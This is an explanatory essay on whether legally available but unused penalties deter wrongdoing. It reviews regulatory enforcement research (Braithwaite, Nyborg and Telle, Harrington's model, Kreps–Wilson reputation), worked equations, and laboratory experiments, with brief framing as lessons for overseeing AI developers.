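# Do sanctions that are never used still deter? The evidence and its lessons for AI oversight

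## What an unused sanction can and cannot tell us

A dormant sanction is a penalty that the law allows but the authority has never or almost never imposed. Many regulators hold such a penalty, such as the power to close a plant, revoke a licence or cut off public money, but from day to day they inspect, write letters and negotiate. The standard American example is the student-privacy law FERPA, under which a school can lose its federal funding. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025) notes that the Department of Education has never imposed a financial penalty under it. Some rules for AI developers also combine monitoring and requests with a penalty held in reserve, so it matters there too whether dormant sanctions change behaviour.

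A record of zero penalties cannot show whether a sanction deters. The count is zero if every school, bank or factory obeys the law, but it is also zero if the authority never punishes anybody, however many of them break it.

### The terms

Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the firm that suffers it. General deterrence is the effect of a penalty, or its threat, on other people and firms. A sanction that has never been imposed cannot deter specifically, so any effect it has must be general. General deterrence usually works through news of penalties, but an unused sanction produces none. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington 2015), a review of research on regulators' methods, distinguishes firms that react to hearing of enforcement against others from firms that react simply to knowing the rules. An unused sanction can deter only through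 knowledge of the rules.

A threat's strength is usually measured by the expected penalty, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. If one violator in a hundred is fined €1 million, the expected penalty is €10,000. In the textbook model, which the economist Heyes sets out in a review of environmental enforcement, a firm that cares only about its average profit complies if and only if *c* ≤ *π* × *P*, where *c* is the cost of complying, *π* the probability of detection and *P* the penalty. A firm that would have to spend €15,000 to comply would therefore break the rule and risk the €1 million fine.

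That formula assumes that detection leads to punishment. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) separates the chance that the regulator catches a violator from the chance that it then punishes the violator. For a dormant sanction, the chance of punishment after detection has so far been zero or close to it. A firm that relied on that record would ignore the penalty, however large it was.

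An unused sanction can deter only people who think it may yet be used. The social psychologist Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, describes a model in which people respond to their own estimate of the risk of getting caught and punished, whatever the true risk. A threat is credible, by contrast, if the authority would have reason to carry it out when defied. Belief and credibility usually go together, but an authority with no intention of acting may still frighten firms that do not know this. The criminologist Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, asked how far regulators can bluff their way to a reputation for invincibility, and left the answer to fieldwork.

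Under monitored voluntary compliance, the authority watches conduct and asks for correction, keeping penalties in reserve. Much pollution control works this way, which is why so much of the data on rarely used penalties concerns factories and rivers.

### Four ways for a sanction to lie unused

A sanction that the authority has never used is the clearest example, but in some ways the hardest to interpret, because nobody, including the authority, knows how a contested case would go, how long it would take or how a court would view the sanction.

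A rarely used sanction differs from one that is never used, because even a few cases show firms how large the penalty is and give some evidence that the regulator is willing to impose it. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Braithwaite identified a cluster among 96 Australian regulators that he called Benign Big Guns, which had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence. Knowing which of these agencies had never used their powers, and which had used them once, memorably, would help a good deal in judging whether the powers deterred firms.

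Sometimes an authority, a court or a legislature formally suspends a penalty for a time. The penalty then goes unused because it is suspended, so the count of zero is not evidence about conduct. But researchers can use the date of the suspension to study deterrence, because they know when the threat changed.

The last situation, and probably the most common, is that the regulator uses milder steps instead of the penalty. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, describe this at the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority. The law allowed up to 15 years' imprisonment, but an inspector who found a violation normally sent a letter that named the fault, set a deadline and asked for proof of correction. If the proof arrived, the matter ended. From 1997 to 2002 inspectors found at least one violation in about 79 per cent of inspections, while over the longer period from 1992 they considered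 prosecution after about 3 per cent. However, firms paid for their own inspections, up to about €25,000 each, and a bad result brought the next one sooner. A firm that complies under such a system may be responding to the inspection bill rather than to the prison sentence, which the authority hardly ever sought.

### Why the count is zero

A sanction may go unused because the threat of it works. Nyborg and Telle point out that, in theory, a harsh enough expected penalty would leave nothing to punish, provided firms made no mistakes. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, says that "a convincing threat never has to be carried out". Carrigan and Harrington give the example of New York's squeegee men, who wiped windscreens in traffic in the hope of a tip. Arrests fell after the police stepped up enforcement. Arrests would also have fallen if the police had lost interest, so the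 example is persuasive only because we know that enforcement had increased.

A sanction may also go unused because violations go undetected. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, ran an experiment with the Norwegian environmental agency on rules about hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. The agency picked firms at random and either asked them to fill in a checklist themselves or sent an official to fill in the same checklist on the premises. Officials found violations at 54 per cent of the firms they visited, while self-reports revealed violations at 30 per cent. Because chance decided which firms were visited, the two groups should have had similar violation rates, so an agency relying on self-reports would have missed more than four violators in ten. Some of those firms may have been ignorant of the rules rather than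 dishonest, but either way their violations would be missing from the agency's records. Before 2007 the agency had put hardly any resources into these rules and considered audits or sanctions only after a tip from outside, so a clean record from those years would have been very weak evidence of compliance.

The authority may also know about violations and lack the will or the means to punish them. The best evidence that this is widespread comes from the survey behind Braithwaite's cluster. *Of Manners Gentle* (Grabosky and Braithwaite, 1986) counted the convictions that the 96 Australian agencies had obtained in three years. About a third of the agencies never prosecuted. This was not for lack of offences, since one survey in the Australian Capital Territory had found that 32 per cent of petrol pumps gave short measure. Prosecution varied with the relation between the agency and the firms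 it oversaw. None of the nine agencies responsible for fifty or fewer companies had prosecuted anyone, while the median for agencies with more than a thousand companies was 30.5 convictions. Among agencies that oversaw a single industry, those dealing mainly with big companies had a median of 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 22.5 for those dealing with smaller or mixed companies.

Braithwaite acknowledged that the survey did not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. A regulator that knows its twenty firms personally may get better conduct out of them than a court would. The survey also could not show whether agencies held back because they were friendly with the firms or because they feared them. The Reserve Bank never prosecuted the trading banks, and Grabosky and Braithwaite could not say whether this was because the banks were powerful or because the two sides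 belonged to the same social circle. But the figures do show that it is ordinary for an agency overseeing a few large firms to prosecute none of them, and that this can be explained without assuming the firms obeyed the rules.

Severity can also make an agency less willing to use a sanction. Braithwaite argues that taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency with no other sanction cannot politically use it except against the most extraordinary offences, and firms can see this.

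Finally, people might have complied anyway. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists reasons why a factory might keep its emissions down without any penalty in view: it may be cheap to do, neighbours or investors may press for it, or the managers may simply care. In Indonesia, during years when formal regulation was largely absent, factories' pollution still varied with the income and education of the people living nearby. (Shimshack's own conclusion is that regulation and enforcement remain critical all the same.)

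People can easily credit an unused sanction with changes that were already under way, just as they can with a voluntary programme. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals to half the 1988 level by 1995, with no penalty for declining. Releases fell by 55 per cent, but part of the fall had happened before the programme began, and an international treaty was phasing out two of the chemicals. According to Carrigan and Harrington, some studies attribute declines of up to 45 per cent to the programme, while others attribute close to nothing.

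The four explanations lead to different expectations about what an outsider would find, and about what would happen if the penalty disappeared.

| Why the count is zero | Compliance that an outsider would find | If the penalty disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The threat works | High | Compliance falls |
| Violations go undetected | Lower than the authority's files suggest | Little changes |
| The authority lacks the will or means | Often low, with known violations in the files | Little changes, unless firms had believed the bluff |
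| People would comply anyway | High | Nothing changes |

In a real population of firms, the same penalty may deter one, go unnoticed by another and be irrelevant to a third, so the useful question is how much of the compliance is due to the penalty.

### Telling the explanations apart

In an invented example, two countries each require chemical warehouses to keep their sprinklers working, with fines of up to €1 million for violations. Each country has 1,000 such warehouses, and neither regulator has fined anybody in ten years. An engineering firm independent of both regulators inspects 200 randomly chosen warehouses in each country. It finds working sprinklers at 190 (95 per cent) in the first country and 80 (40 per cent) in the second.

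Judging by the audit, some 600 warehouses in the second country are probably breaking the law, so the clean record there cannot mean that warehouses generally obey it. Either the regulator does not know about the violations or it knows and does not act, and its inspection files would show which. In the first country, the audit rules out mass violation as an explanation for the clean record.

But the 95 per cent does not show that the fine deters, because insurers may refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. Suppose a third country has the same insurers and the same kind of warehouse, but its law carries no fine, and engineers find 94 per cent compliance there. The first country's fine then accounts for about one percentage point, which is well within the sampling error. Now suppose the second country's warehouses are old and uninsured, and only 10 per cent of similar warehouses elsewhere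 comply without a fine. The second country's fine then accounts for 30 points, so it is much more effective than the first country's, even though a smaller share of warehouses comply.

The engineers' visit gives researchers one of the things they need, a measure of compliance that does not come from the enforcer. Such measures are often missing. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described American pollution control as a system in which inspections were infrequent and penalties were rare even for detected violations, yet firms were thought to comply much of the time. Later writers called this the Harrington paradox and treated it as an established fact. Nyborg and Telle checked the sources and found little evidence of high compliance; two studies of lax American and British enforcement reported violation rates often far above 50 per cent. They add that even high compliance would be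 a paradox only if complying cost more than the expected penalty, and good data on those costs are scarce.

The next requirement is that the threat changes while everything else stays the same. Comparing places with harsh and mild penalties is not enough, because conduct also affects penalties. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, which reports a series of experimental games, notes that high crime leads societies to punish more severely, so severe punishment and crime can rise together. It is also hard to separate the effects of changes that happen at the same time. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of American mines from 2004 to 2009, was able to separate a rise in fines from a rise in inspections. Mines did not become safer when fines rose and inspections stayed at their old rate, but accidents fell significantly once inspections also increased. An analyst who saw only the start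 and end of the period might well have credited the fines alone.

The remaining requirement is a comparison group of similar firms that did not experience the change, and random selection is the surest way to get one. In Telle's experiment, the Norwegian agency sent a randomly chosen set of importers a letter announcing many more audits and reminding them that it could report serious violations to the police. When the audits came, these firms did no better than those that had not received the letter. Telle connects this with the habit of warning first, since a firm that expects a second chance loses little by waiting to comply. However, the experiment was small, and it could not show whether the importers disbelieved the letter or believed it but still did not act on it.

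Evidence about a penalty that no authority has ever imposed is rarely complete, and each kind of evidence supplies a part. Formal models can show when a threat could deter without being used. In Nyborg and Telle's model of warnings, full compliance and no compliance are both stable under the same law and the same budget, so no one could predict from the statute which would occur. In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the threat at will and observe every violation, but the stakes are small and the players have no lawyers. Studies of companies involve real stakes, but most measure the effect of actual inspections and fines.

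The histories of particular laws are the most direct evidence on dormant sanctions, though they seldom include a comparison group. They are most informative when outsiders can measure compliance, as when a law requires clinical trial results to appear in a public registry. AI laws are recent, and a few years without a fine would fit any of the four explanations.

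## Theory: when a threat that is never carried out can work

The economic theory of deterrence, as Ramanambonona notes, began with a 1968 article by the American economist Gary Becker. The textbook rule that a firm complies if complying costs less than the expected penalty traces back to that article. If *c* is the cost of complying, *F* the fine and *p* the probability of having to pay it, the break-even probability is *p* = *c*/*F*. If complying costs $10,000, a $1 million fine deters the firm if it thinks the chance of paying is above 1 per cent. With a $50 million fine, a chance above 1 in 5,000 is enough.

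Fluet and Mungan argue that when punishment is costly to impose and also damages the offender's reputation, an authority that cuts its inspections and raises the fine in proportion will almost never deter as well for less money. If the authority seldom catches anybody, a clean record means little, so a firm has less reason to want one. The fine then has to rise more than proportionally to make up for the weaker fear of disgrace. The difficulty with a dormant sanction is explaining why anybody would put the chance of punishment above zero when nobody has ever been punished.

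### Bluff and reputation

Nyborg and Telle pointed out that a severe threat stays unused when everybody believes it, because nobody breaks the rule. A threat costs the authority money when it fails, because the authority must then either punish or back down in public.

A threat fails when firms can work out in advance that the authority would not want to carry it out. *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), by the economist Reinhard Selten, gives the classic demonstration. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a shop. The chain can respond with a price war, which ruins the rival but also costs the chain more than sharing the market would. It would like to frighten off later rivals by fighting the early ones. But in the twentieth town no later rivals remain, so the chain will share the market, and the twentieth rival, knowing this,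 will open. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore not deter the twentieth rival, so the chain will share that market too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival opens a shop and the chain never fights. If we replace the chain with a regulator that finds court cases expensive, and the rivals with firms deciding whether to break a rule, the threat of prosecution deters nobody.

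Selten called this a paradox because he thought a sensible chain would still fight early on. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), showed that fighting early is sensible if there is even a little doubt about the chain's character. In a regulatory version of their model, an authority oversees 100 firms, which decide one after another whether to break a rule. A firm gains as much from an unpunished violation as it loses from a punished one, so it will break the rule unless it thinks the chance of punishment is at least one half. The firms believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the authority always punishes, and that otherwise it dislikes punishing. The authority values one firm's obedience more than it dislikes carrying out one punishment.

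In this setting the first 91 firms comply. Even an authority that dislikes punishing would punish an early violator, since letting it off would show all the later firms that it dislikes punishing. The early firms can see this, so they obey and the authority never has to punish them. Towards the end, too few firms remain for a reputation to be worth much. A firm complies if and only if the initial doubt exceeds (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of firms left, including itself. With ten firms left, this threshold is 1 in 1,024, just under the initial doubt of 1 in 1,000, so the firm complies. With nine left, it is 1 in 512, and a firm will risk a violation.

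So a sanction can go unused for 91 firms in a row and still be the reason they all complied, even though the authority was very probably bluffing. The bluff works only until someone sees the authority let a violator off. In the model, after a single such case, every later firm knows the authority is soft and violates. Real authorities have more leeway, because they can say that the offence was small or the evidence poor, and because no firm knows that it is the last. But the model still shows that a count of penalties is not enough to judge whether an authority has kept its reputation. It may have kept it if nobody has openly defied it, but has probably lost it if it has often tolerated open defiance.

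### Harrington's model: a fine that nobody pays

Winston Harrington, whose description of lax American pollution control gave rise to the Harrington paradox, also offered an explanation for it. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out his model in general form. The authority sorts firms into two groups. Inspectors seldom visit the lenient group, and a violation there may carry no fine, but it moves the firm into the strict group, where inspections are frequent and violations bring a fine. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance of returning to the lenient one.

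*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives the equations for inspection probabilities of 0.2 in the lenient group and 0.5 in the strict group. It uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a dollar of cost next period counts as 90 cents today. If we add that a firm has a 0.2 chance of returning to the lenient group after a clean strict inspection, and that there is no fine in the lenient group, the rest takes a few lines of algebra.

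Consider a firm that violates while in the lenient group and complies while in the strict one. Let *L* be the total discounted cost that it expects from now on if it is in the lenient group, and *S* the same for the strict group. In the lenient group it pays nothing this period, and with probability 0.2 an inspector catches it and moves it. In the strict group it pays *c*, and it returns with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. So:

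*L* = 0.9 × (0.8*L* + 0.2*S*)

*S* = *c* + 0.9 × (0.1*L* + 0.9*S*)

The first equation gives *L* = 0.643*S*. Putting that into the second gives *S* = 7.57*c*, and hence *L* = 4.86*c*.

If a firm in the strict group keeps violating, it never gets out and pays an expected 0.5*F* in every period, which adds up to 0.5*F*/(1 − 0.9) = 5*F*. Complying is cheaper if 7.57*c* is less than 5*F*, that is, if the fine is more than about 1.51*c*.

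In the lenient group, the same firm does better by violating. A move to the strict group would cost it *S* − *L* = 2.70*c*, but the chance of being moved is 0.2 and the cost falls in the next period. The expected cost today is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 × 2.70*c* = 0.49*c*, which is less than the *c* it would spend on complying.

In each period, a fifth of the lenient group moves to the strict group, and a tenth of the strict group moves back. The two flows balance when the strict group is twice as large as the lenient one. Firms therefore spend two-thirds of their time in the strict group and comply two-thirds of the time. Nobody pays a fine, because violations in the lenient group carry none and nobody violates in the strict group. The average inspection rate is (1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.4. If the authority inspected every firm at that same rate, Becker's rule would require a fine of *c*/0.4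 = 2.5*c*.

Part of the drop from 2.5*c* to 1.51*c* comes simply from inspecting the strict group more often, since a rate of 0.5 would by itself bring the necessary fine down to 2*c*. The hope of getting out does the rest. But the comparison flatters the scheme, because uniform inspection with a fine above 2.5*c* would make every firm comply all the time. Changing the chance of return, and leaving everything else alone, shows what the authority gives up:

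| Chance of return after a clean strict inspection | Smallest fine that works | Share of time firms comply | Average inspection rate | Fine needed under uniform inspection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00*c* | All, once caught | 0.50 | 2.0*c* |
| 0.2 | 1.51*c* | 67% | 0.40 | 2.5*c* |
| 0.5 | 1.11*c* | 44% | 0.33 | 3.0*c* |
| 1 | 0.77*c* | 29% | 0.29 | 3.5*c* |

In the last row, a fine smaller than the cost of complying still induces some compliance, which could not happen under Becker's rule, but firms violate most of the time. Friesen concludes more generally that sorting firms into groups helps only when the authority is content with partial compliance. If it also wants firms in the lenient group to comply, the expected fine in that group must exceed *c*, and the threat of the strict group adds nothing.

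Harrington's scheme increases the deterrent effect of a fine that firms already believe in. With a 0.2 chance of return, the prospect of release makes the strict group's fine about a third more effective than it would be alone. If firms thought the authority would never collect the fine, *F* would effectively be zero, firms could violate indefinitely at no cost, and the nuisance of inspections would be the only reason to avoid the strict group. The model can therefore explain why a moderate fine goes unpaid for years in an industry that complies fairly well, but only if firms are assumed to believe in the fine.

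People also respond less neatly than the equations require. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 American students play the part of firms. In one version complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the strict group was only 150, but a clean inspection gave a 90 per cent chance of release. A perfectly calculating player would always violate in the lenient group and always comply in the strict one. The students complied 11 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 63 per cent in the strict group. That is a large difference in the right direction, though more than a third of the strict-group choices were violations. (Studies of American paper mills and Canadian petroleum storage sites have found inspection patterns that fit the model.)

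*Regulatory Dealing* explains the same puzzle differently. The authority tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. Suppose a company has two plants, complying costs $10,000 at each, and the expected penalty for a violation is $8,000 at each. Without a deal, the company complies at neither, because the expected penalty is less than the cost of complying. The authority now offers to overlook the second plant if the company cleans up the first, and to pursue both if it does not. Refusing costs the company an expected $16,000 and accepting costs $10,000, so it accepts. The company cleans up the first plant only because of the threat of penalties, but an outsider would see a known violation at the second go unpenalized and might conclude that the authority was neglecting its job.

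### The benign big gun

Harrington's authority needs only one fine, but many dormant sanctions are far more drastic. The best-known argument for them concerns the milder responses available alongside them. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose that a regulator should have an enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe responses. In their example, an inspector first tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, the next steps are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. The regulator escalates only when the firm refuses to cooperate, and returns to milder responses when the firm reforms.

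The rule of answering like with like comes from game theory, where it is called tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had argued that it suits regulation, because a regulator that starts gently gains the cooperation of willing firms and loses only one round to the others. Ayres and Braithwaite argue further that the harsher the sanctions a regulator can escalate to, the more cases it can settle with its mildest measures, because both sides know that refusal leads to escalation. Their model was a group of Australian agencies that Braithwaite had called Benign Big Guns. They acknowledged that the claim was speculation, since the survey had not measured those agencies' results.

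One objection is that firms do not believe in a penalty too severe to use, such as taking a television station off the air. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves raise this objection to regulators that have no milder penalty. In criminal justice, too, juries that thought the death penalty excessive for rape refused to convict, and many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory prison. A country with nuclear weapons and no army may be easier to coerce than one that can answer a small provocation with a small response.

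They reply that milder penalties make the severe one believable again. Suppose firms put the chance that a regulator would close a plant for a first violation at 1 in 1,000. They might still put the chance of a fine after an ignored warning at 1 in 2, of prosecution after an ignored fine at 1 in 4, and of closure after an ignored conviction at 1 in 4. A plant that held out to the end would then face a 1 in 32 chance of closure. These figures are invented, but they show how a penalty that is not credible as a first response can be fairly credible as a fourth. By then the firm has also made itself look bad, which makes closing it politically easier.

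Escalating in steps also discourages delay. If a regulator negotiates before it punishes, a sensible firm may refuse at first even when complying is cheap, because refusing postpones the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that this stops being worthwhile once each refusal brings a heavier response and more frequent inspections. A firm that can see the next step may also accept a mild punishment voluntarily, so the regulator does not have to spend resources imposing it.

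These arguments support leaving the most severe sanction unused only when the authority regularly uses milder ones. They give little reason to expect deterrence from an unused sanction when the law provides only a single, catastrophic penalty.

A regulator with little power can still deter for a time if it appears powerful. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study by Keith Hawkins of British water-pollution inspectors. Court fines were trivial, so the inspectors emphasised the humiliation of appearing in court and acted as though compliance were inevitable. One firm willing to go to court could have exposed the bluff, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that it would last long in a country as litigious as the United States. A regulator can also damage its own image. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, one of the original Benign Big Guns, complained publicly that gaps in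 the law had made the tribunal "a toothless tiger".

Fear of punishment may deter without any calculation. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who thinks of a way to cheat, immediately thinks of trouble with the tax office, and then remembers that he is an honest man. He never estimates *p* or *F*. On this account, the penalty matters because it interrupts the thought of cheating, and an inspector who openly threatened him with it would only make him want to resist. The idea is plausible, but this kind of deterrence is hard to distinguish from honesty. In his fieldwork with nursing-home inspectors, Braithwaite found that homes often agreed to costly improvements even where the authority never took legal action. When asked why, managers said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed.

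### Braithwaite's second thoughts

Braithwaite later narrowed the theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014), drawing on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues on popular resistance to governments. Non-violent campaigns succeeded twice as often as armed ones, and a violent wing made a peaceful campaign less effective. If a more severe threat always helped, movements able to turn to armed struggle should have done better than those that had renounced it. Braithwaite concluded that this "refutes" the benign big gun as a general theory. The research shows that a severe last resort can do harm just by being available, but it concerns violence, which is very different from regulatory sanctions such as revoking a licence, and it doesn't show that fines or closures have the same effect.

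*Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite 2018) shifts the emphasis in a way that bears more directly on business regulation. Braithwaite reads the research on crime as showing that the severity of punishment seldom predicts whether people obey, while the certainty of detection often does. He also stresses defiance. On his reading of psychological experiments, mild coercion usually provokes more resistance than submission, and only heavy coercion reverses this. A first small step can still work if the offender takes it as a sign that more will follow. He no longer relies on a top sanction that is never used, and proposes that general deterrence needs a small number of cases that escalate towards it. He says nobody has tested this proposal.

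By 2022 Braithwaite was asking for more punishment of companies. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite 2022) takes it as established that no society punishes corporate crime enough to prevent it, and argues that the criminal law must be enforced "with sufficient frequency". He does not say how often that is, but proposes that authorities adjust punishment step by step and watch whether offending rises, which requires a reliable measure of offending.

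Braithwaite's 2018 essay also explains how a threat can work without being carried out. A Texas ranger with one bullet faces a lynch mob and promises to shoot the first man who steps forward, and nobody does. Braithwaite takes the logic from the policy scholar Mark Kleiman. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms and can afford one prosecution. If all the firms violate and it picks one at random, each faces a 1 per cent risk of prosecution. If instead it publishes a ranked list of the firms and promises to prosecute the highest-placed violator, the firm at the top faces certain prosecution and complies. That leaves the second firm next in line, so it complies too, and so on down to the hundredth. The regulator never has to use its one prosecution. This works only if the regulator can see which firms are violating and every firm believes it would prosecute the highest-placed violator.

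### What a record of zero penalties rules out

All these arguments depend on what firms believe, and firms can learn from the authority's record. If the authority has known about many violations and punished none, the probability of punishment cannot be very high. Simple statistics gives an upper limit on that probability.

Suppose the authority penalises each violation it knows about with the same probability *q*, independently of the other cases. The probability that *n* known violations in a row go unpunished is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *q* were any higher, *n* cases would produce at least one penalty more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on *q*.

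After 100 known violations without a penalty, the bound is about 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. With no known violations it is 100 per cent, because an untested sanction might be used on the first violation.

The bound's implications for a firm depend on how much the firm stands to lose. At *n* = 1,000, the expected loss is at most about $3,000 from a $1 million fine and $150,000 from losing $50 million in public funding. A firm facing $10,000 in compliance costs can therefore disregard the fine with some confidence, but the record alone does not justify disregarding the loss of funding. The firm's break-even probability is 1 per cent for the fine and 0.02 per cent for the funding. The bound falls below the first figure after about 300 unpunished violations and below the second after about 15,000. In principle, then, a very severe sanction can still deter after a period of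 disuse long enough to stop a moderate one from deterring.

But the $150,000 is an upper bound on a firm's expected loss, not an estimate of it, and we would also see a thousand unpunished violations if *q* were zero. If we treat every value of *q* as equally likely beforehand, a common rule of thumb gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.1 per cent, and an expected loss of about $50,000. Someone who had watched the authority back away from every confrontation would put both figures lower.

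More severe penalties are also less likely to be used. The calculation applied the same 0.3 per cent to the fine and to the funding, because the record is the same for both. If the authority is fifty times less willing to take away $50 million than to impose a $1 million fine, the two threats have the same expected value and the extra severity adds no deterrence. The bound covers only violations that the authority knows about. If it detects one violation in ten, a firm deciding whether to break the rule should divide the $150,000 by ten.

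The assumption that the cases are alike can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose 995 of the 1,000 violators corrected their violations after a warning letter and five refused. An authority that keeps its most severe penalty for firms that refuse has had only five occasions to use it. The upper bound for *n* = 5 is 45 per cent, so a firm planning to defy the authority would learn very little from the long record of zeros. The deals described in *Regulatory Dealing* raise the same problem, because the authority deliberately overlooks some violations. Applying the formula to a real law requires knowing what the violators did after the authority contacted them.

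### How fear fades, and what a law can do without it

People remember a penalty that the authority has used at least once, an advantage that the 3/*n* calculation leaves out. Dilme and Garrett (2019), in *Residual Deterrence*, start from the observation that publicised successes of law enforcement reduce offending for a time. A standard model of inspectors and offenders does not predict this, because in it a past conviction has no effect on the next inspection. Their explanation is that enforcement is expensive to start, because an authority has to hire specialists, do research and coordinate its staff. After a conviction, firms infer that the authority has already done this and is probably still active, so they behave. As time passes without another conviction, they come to think that the authority has turned to other things, and offending gradually returns to its old level.

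The benefits of a police crackdown sometimes continue after it has ended, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Dilme and Garrett's model suggests that an authority could deter a good deal of wrongdoing with occasional cases, so long as the gaps between them are not too long. Firms may still fear a sanction that has never been used, for the reasons Kreps and Wilson gave, but no past case has renewed that fear.

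Some laws may change behaviour without any fear of the authority. The American legal scholar Richard McAdams developed this idea in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). People often want to coordinate with others, and a law helps them predict what others will do. Two drivers who meet at a junction both want to avoid a crash, and a give-way sign lets them both know who should go first, even when no police officer is present. A ban on smoking in restaurants works partly this way. The smoker expects other diners to complain, the diners expect the smoker to give in, and both want to avoid a confrontation. A law can also carry information. If legislators ban something, people may infer that it is more dangerous, or more widely disliked, than they had thought.

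The coordinating effect is weaker where a firm gains from breaking the law regardless of what other firms do. A warehouse owner who skips a sprinkler repair, for example, saves the same money whether or not the warehouse next door has working sprinklers. The effect is stronger where managers would willingly bear the cost of complying if they were sure their competitors were bearing it too. An unenforced law can be enough for these managers if they expect others to obey it.

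That expectation needs some support from what people see around them. Works in Progress' *How the War on Drunk Driving Was Won* describes a cycle in which deterrence makes an offence rarer, so it seems less normal and becomes rarer still. The cycle can presumably also run in reverse. A manager who watches competitors openly break a rule for years learns that the authority does not punish them and that honest firms are the exception.

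## Experiments with penalties that were weak, unused or unenforced

Theories of deterrence depend on what people believe about a penalty, which company records seldom reveal. Experimenters can control what people know about the penalty and try to separate fear of it from similar-looking effects. For example, people may take a penalty as a sign of what is right or of what others will do, and a letter that mentions a penalty may remind them of a rule they had forgotten.

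### A fine that players could threaten or waive

For *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) recruited 238 students at the University of Bonn and paired them anonymously as investor and trustee. Each player received ten money units. The investor could send any part of the ten to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The investor also stated how much he wanted back, and the trustee then chose how much to return. If the investor sent all ten units and the trustee returned 20 of the tripled 30, both finished with 20. Each pair played only once, so a selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who expected that would send nothing.

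In the first experiment, 24 pairs played this game. In another 45 pairs, the investor could also announce in advance that the trustee would lose four units if she returned less than he had asked for. The trustee knew whether he had made this threat and, if he had not, that he could have.

| | No fine available (24 pairs) | Fine threatened (30 pairs) | Fine available but waived (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
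| Units the investor sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Units the trustee returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

A third of the trustees threatened with a fine returned nothing, while every trustee whose investor had waived the fine returned something. Investors who waived the fine also sent more, and trustees returned more when they received more, which explains part of the gap. But when Fehr and Rockenbach held constant the amounts sent and requested, the threat still reduced returns by about 4.6 units.

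The fine was weak. Investors who threatened it asked for roughly 14 units back on average, but a trustee who ignored them lost only four. The threat therefore gave selfish trustees no reason to pay what the investor wanted, and it gave generous ones some reason to take offence. The degree of offence seems to have depended on how much the investor demanded. When he asked for no more than would leave the two players equally well off, the threat reduced the share returned from 43 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. When he asked for more, the threat reduced the share from 60 to 22 per cent.

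These comparisons are weakened by the fact that investors chose whether to threaten the fine. Chance decided only which pairs had it available. Across all 45 pairs that had it, trustees returned 8.2 units on average, against 7.8 in the pairs that did not, so having the fine available made almost no difference overall. The group of 15 is also small, although a further 50 pairs produced the same pattern. In that second experiment, investors first saw charts of how the earlier trustees had behaved, and 34 of the 50 still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that these investors wanted to punish cheats even if it cost them money.

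The trustees in the right-hand column of the table knew for certain that they would not pay the fine, so they were responding to a signal of trust, not to fear of it. Their behaviour does not show the effect of a dormant sanction, because a firm that faces one cannot be sure it will go unused unless the authority publicly promises not to use its power.

### Punishment that players seldom needed

In a public good game, each member of a group receives tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters increase the pot and divide it equally among the group. The group earns the most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens and still taking a share of the pot. In many versions, players can then pay to fine anyone who held tokens back.

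Early experiments of this type suggested that punishment cost more than it gained. Economists at the University of Nottingham suspected that the games had been too short, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on their research. Gächter, Renner and Sefton therefore compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis's summary, the possibility of punishment raised both cooperation and earnings in fixed groups that played for 50 rounds. Players contributed more and spent less on punishing each other. "So punishment just works as a threat," Gächter told the journalist Bryner in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, adding that players very rarely needed to use it.

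The long game is the closest laboratory counterpart to a sanction that goes unused because the threat of it works. Its ending is also what we would expect from Kreps and Wilson's reputation model. According to the magazine Discover, average earnings dropped massively in the fiftieth and final round, when some players took a chance and others punished because nobody could retaliate any more.

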